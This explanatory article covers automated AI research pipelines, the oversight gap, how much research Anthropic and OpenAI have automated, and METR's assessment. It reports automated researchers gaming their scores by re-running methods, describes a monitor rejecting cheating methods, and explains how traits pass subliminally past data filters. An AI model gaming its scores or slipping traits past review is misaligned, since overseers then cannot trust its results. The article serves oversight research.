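# Overseeing automated AI research when no single system modifies itself

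## What is an automated AI research pipeline?

An AI research pipeline is the series of steps a company takes to get from an idea to a trained and tested AI model. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of that work, which is already routine at the leading companies. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI systems write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that AI leads about 26% of its research and development (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*). Each new model is therefore partly the work of earlier models, although none of them has altered its own code or weights.

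### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most frontier models are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word.

The first stage is pretraining. Engineers collect and clean text, and a program repeatedly runs it through the network, each time slightly adjusting the weights, the numbers that determine what the network produces. In *Understanding AI*, leerob compares the weights to knobs that the training loop turns. The resulting model is good at continuing text but rather poor at following instructions.

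Post-training makes the model useful. Developers first show it many examples of tasks with correct responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks come in "environments", simulated workplaces with their own materials and criteria for success. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout, for which a finance expert prepares a data room, Excel sheets and a marking scheme. AI companies buy thousands of these environments.

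Next, staff and sometimes outsiders evaluate the model by measuring what it can do and looking for dangerous behaviour. The company then decides whether to release it and with which safeguards. Staff often use a new model for research before its release. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from a workshop with researchers from the companies. A model can therefore be helping to build its successor before the public has seen it.

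Much of this help comes from agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools. Software around the model gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a code editor or access to a computing cluster. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of budget. Besides explaining what is wrong with a training script, as a chatbot can, an agent can edit the script, launch it, read the error log and try again.

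### The six phases of the research

Training is only part of what an AI company's researchers do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public breakdown of the work, sorting it into six categories and more than sixty tasks. (O\*NET is the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.) Envisioning lists the six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The examples below draw on Epoch AI's tasks, on Toner and colleagues, and on *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

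| Phase | Example |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing which of several research ideas gets scarce computing time |
| Design | Planning an experiment to find out whether a new training technique improves performance |
| Build | Writing the experiment's code and generating its dataset |
| Run | Watching a training run, catching a fault and restoring the run to health |
| Analyse | Working out the reason for an unexpected result |
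| Communicate | Writing a memo on the main findings |

AI systems have a part in most of these phases. One company employee told Toner and colleagues' workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built himself. AI systems can help even in the "decide" phase. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

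Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 2, a person mostly leads the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI system completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI calls the ratings subjective and warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

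### One system that rewrites itself, and several that build another

Older accounts of self-improving AI involve a single machine. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber later described the "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change is beneficial. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, points out that real engineering can almost never meet that condition, so current systems make the change first and test it afterwards. In one of the essay's examples, AIDE² from the start-up Weco, one agent rewrote another's code for eight days, and the result beat a version that human engineers had spent two years tuning. Even here, the agent that did the editing was separate from the one it edited.

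A company's pipeline spreads the work further. Suppose that a company wants its next model to be better at fixing software bugs:

1. Model A writes tens of thousands of practice problems with solutions.
2. Model B reads them and discards the wrong, repetitive or unsafe ones.
3. Agent C takes what is left, chooses the training settings and starts the run.
4. Model D scores the newly trained model, E.

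If the score is high enough, E goes into the next release, and the company may give it A's job in the following round. The process doesn't change the code or weights of A, B, C or D, but all four have shaped E: A through what it wrote, B through what it let pass, C through the settings, and D through the standard E had to meet. The example is hypothetical, but its parts are common. Toner and colleagues report that companies use language models "at massive scale" to filter training data and to grade solutions.

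People still make several decisions in such a pipeline. They chose bug-fixing as the goal, set the computing budget, wrote the instructions for A and B, and fixed the pass mark for D. They will also decide whether to release E. Similarly, in AISI's account, people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. An OpenAI employee in Scribner's report also says that when new experimental models are trained, AI systems run the experiments under human direction and correct much of their own work. Neither account makes clear how closely anyone looks at the steps in between.

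### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

A small pipeline of this kind is open to unusually close inspection, because its builders described it in full. In 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on work from an Anthropic fellowship programme in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of other, much smaller models. The targets were open models with 2 to 7 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Olmo families. There were ten failures to fix:

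- sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief)
- compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in a disguise that gets past a model's refusals)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data that the model is processing)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants)
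- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five "automated alignment researchers" then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each picked a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and wrote the code. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. Each approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a high-end AI chip. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model and posted the result where all five researchers could see it.

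The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Scores are scaled so that 0 means no change from the untrained model and 1 means perfect behaviour. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

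For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The gains also held on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

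That comparison is biased towards the agents. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. A second comparison seems more informative. Thirty runs that began from a human's idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, so human guidance about where to start had no measurable benefit on problems that come with a ready-made score. People had still chosen the failures, checked the benchmarks by hand and written the rules.

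The automatic checks also had limits. A method was supposed to fail if it damaged the model's general abilities, but every method passed, even though scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from noise. A later scan found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these were re-runs of the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none became a reported result.

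In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158 on an index of general capability against Sonnet 5's 156. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset brought that version to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This test is much closer to model A's job than the main experiment was.

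Anthropic earlier used the same name, automated alignment researchers, for nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The Decoder reported that the gains from that project disappeared in production, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the newer results.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

According to Chan and colleagues, an actor has oversight of AI research to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. An engineer who approves a training configuration she cannot follow is not exercising informed control, and neither is a colleague who understands every detail but has no power to stop the run.

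Oversight demand is the amount of oversight that the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve oversight, which takes both expertise and resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is a difference:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The second term is the oversight that actually happens, which can be well below capacity because a company may skip reviews to save money or through negligence. Suppose model A starts writing twice as many practice problems while the same two engineers read a weekly sample of the same size. The gap widens because the demand for oversight has risen while the oversight achieved has stayed the same. A tool that flags suspicious problems would add capacity, but it would narrow the gap only if somebody used it.

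Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave extensive logs and free researchers' time for review, but they also produce more work to check, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Nobody has a unit for measuring any of this. Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much cost and delay oversight is worth. It is therefore easier to say whether the gap is growing than how large it is.

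### Recursive self-improvement and the word "itself"

AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" for the full automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention. Anthropic and OpenAI use the term similarly but more loosely. In an announcement that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Anthropic wrote of "AI that can build itself" and added, "We are not there yet". OpenAI uses the term for a test, the "RSI Index", which covers tasks such as debugging research systems and improving training recipes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it in July 2026, against 41.7% for GPT-5.5. An explainer on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), objects that the index measures the ability to help with research and leaves open whether an improved system is also better at making the next improvement.

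Pipelines differ in how much of the work people still do and, separately, in whether each round makes the next one more productive. People still do some of the work in the pipeline from A to E, so AISI would not call it recursive self-improvement, but it could already be compounding if E writes better training data than A did. Recursive self-improvement can be defined to cover both, as a process in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which do the same in turn, with little or no human work.

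The word "self" causes trouble in rules. Under the first red line in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself" unless humans explicitly approve and assist. The statement came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading scientists and governance experts. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

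Read literally, "self-improvement" does not cover this pipeline. Model A wrote data that changed model E, but A itself did not change, and neither did B, C or D when they contributed. A company could remove every person from the process and produce a stronger model each month without any system improving itself.

The wider reading is based on the signatories' next sentence, which extends the rule to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". E is such a system. None of the four models created E alone, but the rule still applies if "AI system" can mean the whole pipeline, which is the models together with the software that connects them. Building E then requires explicit human approval and assistance. This seems the better reading, since otherwise a company could avoid the rule by dividing the work among several models.

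Anthropic's experiments show where the two readings differ. The main experiment is outside the rule on either reading, because the small target models are far less capable than Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's work on the early Opus 4.8 is outside the literal rule but arguably inside the wider one. Humans approved and assisted that work by designing the experiment and setting its limits, but the signatories did not specify whether approving a whole project is enough or whether someone must approve each attempt, of which there were fifty-odd here.

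The choice of reading matters in practice because IDAIS later asked developers, in its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. A developer who took the literal reading could do this for A, B, C and D one at a time and leave out the pipeline.

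## How much of the work do AI systems do, task by task?

A developer reporting on its whole pipeline would have to say which parts of the work AI systems do and which people still do. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in 2026. They counted different things, including tasks, lines of code and hours of agent time, so their numbers are hard to compare and readers can easily misread them.

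### From a list of tasks to a grade

Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks and asking which ones machines can do. Epoch AI made its own task list for AI research because the US government's was too coarse. The closest occupation on the government's list has 15 tasks, and the first, analysing problems to develop hardware and software solutions, covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's much finer list divides the category "run", for example, into monitoring training runs, operating the computing cluster and keeping released models available to users, and divides each of these into individual tasks. Epoch AI split a task when AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times.

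With such a list, a company can sort its usage logs by task. If an engineer asks an agent why a training run has stalled, a classifier, typically another language model, reads the session and files it under monitoring runs. Thousands of sessions sorted this way show where staff use AI, but they leave out work done without it, such as when an engineer settles the same question over lunch. To find the AI share of a task, someone must also look at how the rest of it gets done, and then grade the task as a whole.

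Epoch AI's scale for this has six levels.

| Level | Name | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | Works much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task to a meaningful degree | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
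| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

To produce the practice problems from the earlier example at level 2, a researcher writes the script that generates them, with some help, and reads the output. At level 4, she asks for ten thousand bug-fixing problems and approves the finished set. Only level 2 requires her to review everything, so a task can move up the scale partly because people have stopped checking the details. A rising score is therefore a sign of more capable AI, less human checking, or both.

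The levels are also only ranks, so the step from 3 to 4 may not save as much work as the step from 1 to 2, and an average level would mean little. Anthropic instead reports the share of work at or above a given level, which makes more sense.

### Anthropic's 26%

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model graded the tasks on Epoch AI's scale.

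In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work (level 4). More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of what Anthropic measured was at level 5. In February, less than 1% had been at level 4.

Part of the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may be an effect of the cut-off. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a moderate improvement in the models would bring many of them up to level 4 at once. The same effect could make the share rise quickly for a while and then stall at the remaining tasks. It therefore seems unwise to rely heavily on extrapolations of the index. In one such extrapolation, made by Benjamin Todd and relayed in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year.

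The method has two other weaknesses, both of which would push the share up by an amount that is hard to guess. First, Claude graded its own part in the work, and it may overrate AI contributions, which would inflate every figure. Second, the sample came from written records, which capture less of what people decide in conversation, and those decisions are probably among the least automated parts of the job.

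### Code and success rates at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

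Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Agents may write longer code than people would for the same purpose, and they make it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, but probably nobody would have done it, so the fixes were useful without saving Anthropic four years of work.

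The agent's success rate is a more informative measure. Anthropic counts a Claude Code session as a success if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Changes in what staff ask for can also affect the rate, since engineers who learn which problems suit Claude will see more successes even with the same model.

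Two further tests show how uneven the progress is. In one, which Anthropic repeats for each new model, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. The goal and the scoring method are fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

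The other test measures judgement. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher took a detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, though far more slowly than its ability to optimise a known score. It isn't evidence that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the researcher had gone wrong in every case.

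### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are mostly about how much its research staff use coding agents. In mid-August 2026, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts 3.1 agent-workdays to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the time of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. A researcher who runs four agents at once for a four-hour afternoon adds two agent-workdays, whether or not any of the agents produces something useful. The measure is best understood as one of activity, and it gives a rough idea of how much there would be to watch if anyone tried to watch it all.

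OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, into Epoch AI's six phases. Every category grew between January and August, including code for research and infrastructure, which was already the largest in January. Technical help and the monitoring of runs also rose noticeably, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. The growth in technical help fits with falling attendance at the open hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments. One of those teams stopped holding them.

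However, work that uses a small share of tokens can still have a large influence. An agent might need millions of tokens to write and debug a data-processing tool but only a few hundred to recommend which of two projects to drop. Token counts therefore tend to overstate the importance of building tools relative to making decisions.

OpenAI measured success rates by using an agent as classifier and grouping tasks by how long a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose across task lengths. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which may overstate the rates if unclear results are more often failures. Over six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A simple table of results would count these tasks as successes even though the agent did not complete them alone. Anthropic's statistics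 do not count a session that needed correction as a success, so the two companies' success rates cannot be compared directly.

OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as much as these metrics. For example, the number of experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, which allows more experiments with or without agents.

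### Asking the staff

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

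There are good reasons to be more sceptical than that. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about their risks, reviewed the survey and concluded that it provided little evidence either way. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to the framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

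METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this conclusion on other evidence, including its own evaluations. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked an intermediate scenario, in which AI greatly accelerates research long before it automates all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on evidence that outsiders could not see.

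In METR's own survey from May 2026, the estimated gain from AI tools depended heavily on the question. Respondents' median estimate of the gain in speed was 3 times, but they put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. When asked about value in identical wording for each date, they estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR expects speed to overstate value, and it gave reasons to doubt even the lower figures. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gave an outside estimate even lower than the Anthropic staff's: AI was making research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026.

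### From faster tasks to faster research

Even an accurate figure for individual tasks would not give the speed of the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them go eight times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 10, but the other 20 are unchanged, so the project takes 30 hours. It is 3.3 times faster, not 8. In general, if a share *s* of the work goes *k* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

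Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With s = 0.8 and k = 8, the denominator is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which gives the same 3.3. The unchanged part limits the overall speedup to 1/(1 − s), so in this case no improvement in the AI could make the project more than 5 times faster.

| Share of the work that speeds up | 2 times faster | 8 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
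| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 20 |

Anthropic's own figures don't fit the formula. Claude writes about 80% of the code, but *s* is a share of the time that the work used to take, and writing code never took 80% of a researcher's time. Engineers also merge eight times as much code, but that increase is measured in lines, while *k* is a gain in speed for the same work. The 26% doesn't fit either, because it is a share of tasks rather than time, and AI surely also speeds up much of the work at level 3.

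The formula assumes that the project consists of the same work as before, done to the same quality, with the tasks following one after another. If tasks overlap, speeding up one of them helps only when the others are waiting for it. The formula also assumes that the AI creates no new work. If someone needs 10 hours to review what the agents produced in the example above, the project takes 40 hours and the speed-up drops from 3.3 to 2.5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic reports that human code review is now the bottleneck.

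Waiting for experiments is another slow part. A training run that needs a thousand chips for a week takes a week, however quickly an agent wrote the code. The unchanged part may not stay that way, because companies have good reason to work on whatever is holding them up. If AI learns to do that part too, *s* rises, and so does the ceiling.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of this makes it attractive to measure how fast the models themselves are improving instead of going task by task. METR attempted this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed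 internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Claude for its data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

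The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

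Much depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could also be explained by a sudden improvement with one model, Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the newest internal models makes that explanation hard to sustain and, in his account, raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On a simple reading, if the pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. But METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and if the earlier period was unusually slow, some of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

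Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR states that the redactions cover "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

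On the public evidence alone, an acceleration seems likely, but its size is quite uncertain, since a factor of 1.1 would be barely noticeable and a factor of 2.9 would be enormous. The case for "about twice" depends on trusting METR's reading of documents it cannot show. METR disclosed one possible conflict of interest: a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

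The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses a doubling of progress as a warning threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Measurements of this kind are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

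### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up the researchers by considerably more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well the developer's methods use that power, and researchers improve only the methods.

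Let *c* be the growth that comes from more training compute and *a* the growth that comes from better methods. If *c* stays the same and total growth doubles, the methods must improve *m* times faster, where

c + m·a = 2(c + a), so m = 2 + c/a

m is 3 if compute previously contributed as much as better methods, and 2.5 if it contributed half as much. Cotra gives the same range but widens it to 2 to 3, because neither the acceleration nor AI's part in it is known precisely.

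Better methods in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, with the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute (a Cobb-Douglas function). If compute stays fixed, making discoveries *m* times as fast takes *m*² times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times as much. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easier ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more labour. Cotra therefore arrives at a very rough figure of 10 times as much labour.

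Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier given a smaller number in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times faster. Anthropic had said at the time that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, which Redwood Research found hard to believe. If Redwood Research is right, the fourfold gain in Anthropic's March poll would already have nearly doubled progress, so either the poll was too optimistic or progress was faster than Anthropic thought.

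Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close to her estimate. This is weak support, because it is the same kind of self-report that METR found difficult to interpret in May.

The square-root assumption also predicts larger gains from AI than Amdahl's law does. Suppose that half of a research project consists of waiting for experiments. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up everything else tenfold makes the project 1.8 times faster, and even instant labour would only make it twice as fast. Under the square-root assumption, ten times the labour yields 3.2 times the discoveries from the same experiments, and a hundred times the labour yields 10 times the discoveries, because faster researchers can choose and design each experiment better. Nobody has shown which is more accurate at a frontier company, and METR's evidence on bottlenecks is among the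 material that Anthropic redacted. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### Spending, compute and headcount

A regulator without access to usage logs could look at ordinary business figures, such as the capital share of research spending, which Chan and colleagues recommend. This is the share that goes to things like chips and computing time instead of wages, and it should rise if AI systems replace human labour. According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day in mid-August at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that would come to roughly $150,000. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, who used more than $7,000 a day, it would come to $1.75 million, which is more than many companies would pay the researcher. The capital share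 can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as higher chip prices or a larger training run.

A company that shifts computing power from customers to agents working on its own research is probably automating more of that research. Anthropic published a breakdown of its compute between AI development and safety research for one week in July 2026. It cautioned that safety work usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a small effort. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

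Compute can also move quickly between models. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the drop, which implies that total use in these experiments fell by only about 2%. A regulator watching only the Astra figures would have seen a sharp slowdown in research, and the total alone would not have shown that compute had moved.

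Headcount is useful mainly alongside the other two. If a company's models improve faster while its research staff and compute grow at their old rates, something else must be adding to the work, and AI is the obvious candidate. METR used both kinds of data in its assessment. The definition of a researcher needs some care, since OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A company could also hire more people because of automation, for example to review what its agents produce.

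### What an average share hides

None of these measures distinguishes important tasks from minor ones, so Claude could lead 26% of the work without leading much of the most important work. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" in AI's work on the most important parts of model training, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions there without human help.

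How much this lowers the significance of the 26% depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, automating thousands of ordinary tasks speeds up progress. If progress depends more on a few decisions about what to try, the same automation might add little until AI gets better at making those decisions. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. A company could make its figures more useful by reporting the automation level separately for the tasks that most influence the next model, though choosing those tasks takes some judgement.

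Averages also leave out the order of the tasks, which matters most for oversight. Two companies could each have a pipeline of twelve tasks, with AI leading three of them. At one company, AI leads the literature search, the monitoring of a training run and the first draft of the final report. People work on the tasks in between and will notice many of the mistakes. At the other, AI leads three consecutive tasks: writing the training data, filtering it and choosing the training settings. Each of these tasks is at level 4, so in principle a person approves each output. In practice, that person could easily check only the last one, a short configuration file, because the first two tasks produce tens of thousands of practice problems that another model has already checked.

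Both companies would report that AI leads 25% of the work. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to know the longest run of consecutive tasks in which nobody read what passed from one to the next, and how much that work could change the new model. OpenAI's intervention data come close to this for single tasks, since they include successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that ran without any human steering. When the result of one such task goes directly into another, the run gets longer, but the success rate, the number of agent-workdays and the share of work that AI leads can all stay the same.

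## How can a harmful change pass when every step was approved?

A new model can turn out worse than the old one even if a person approves the output of every step in the pipeline, because each approval covers one part while the model learns from all of them together. This can happen in at least five ways. Some have affected models at Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, and others are known only from experiments or simple arithmetic.

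### Traits inherited through generated data

AI developers often train a new model, the "student", on the answers of an existing one, the "teacher". The student can inherit unexpected traits even if developers first filter undesirable answers out of the data, according to Scientific American. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, and *Nature* later published the research. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives the example of a model that seems to pass on a preference for owls.

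Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the experiment step by step:

1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. They train the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
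4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes takes on the teacher's preference and gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In the pipeline from A to E, A would be the teacher, B the filter and E the student. B could work perfectly and still discard nothing, because no single list has anything wrong with it.

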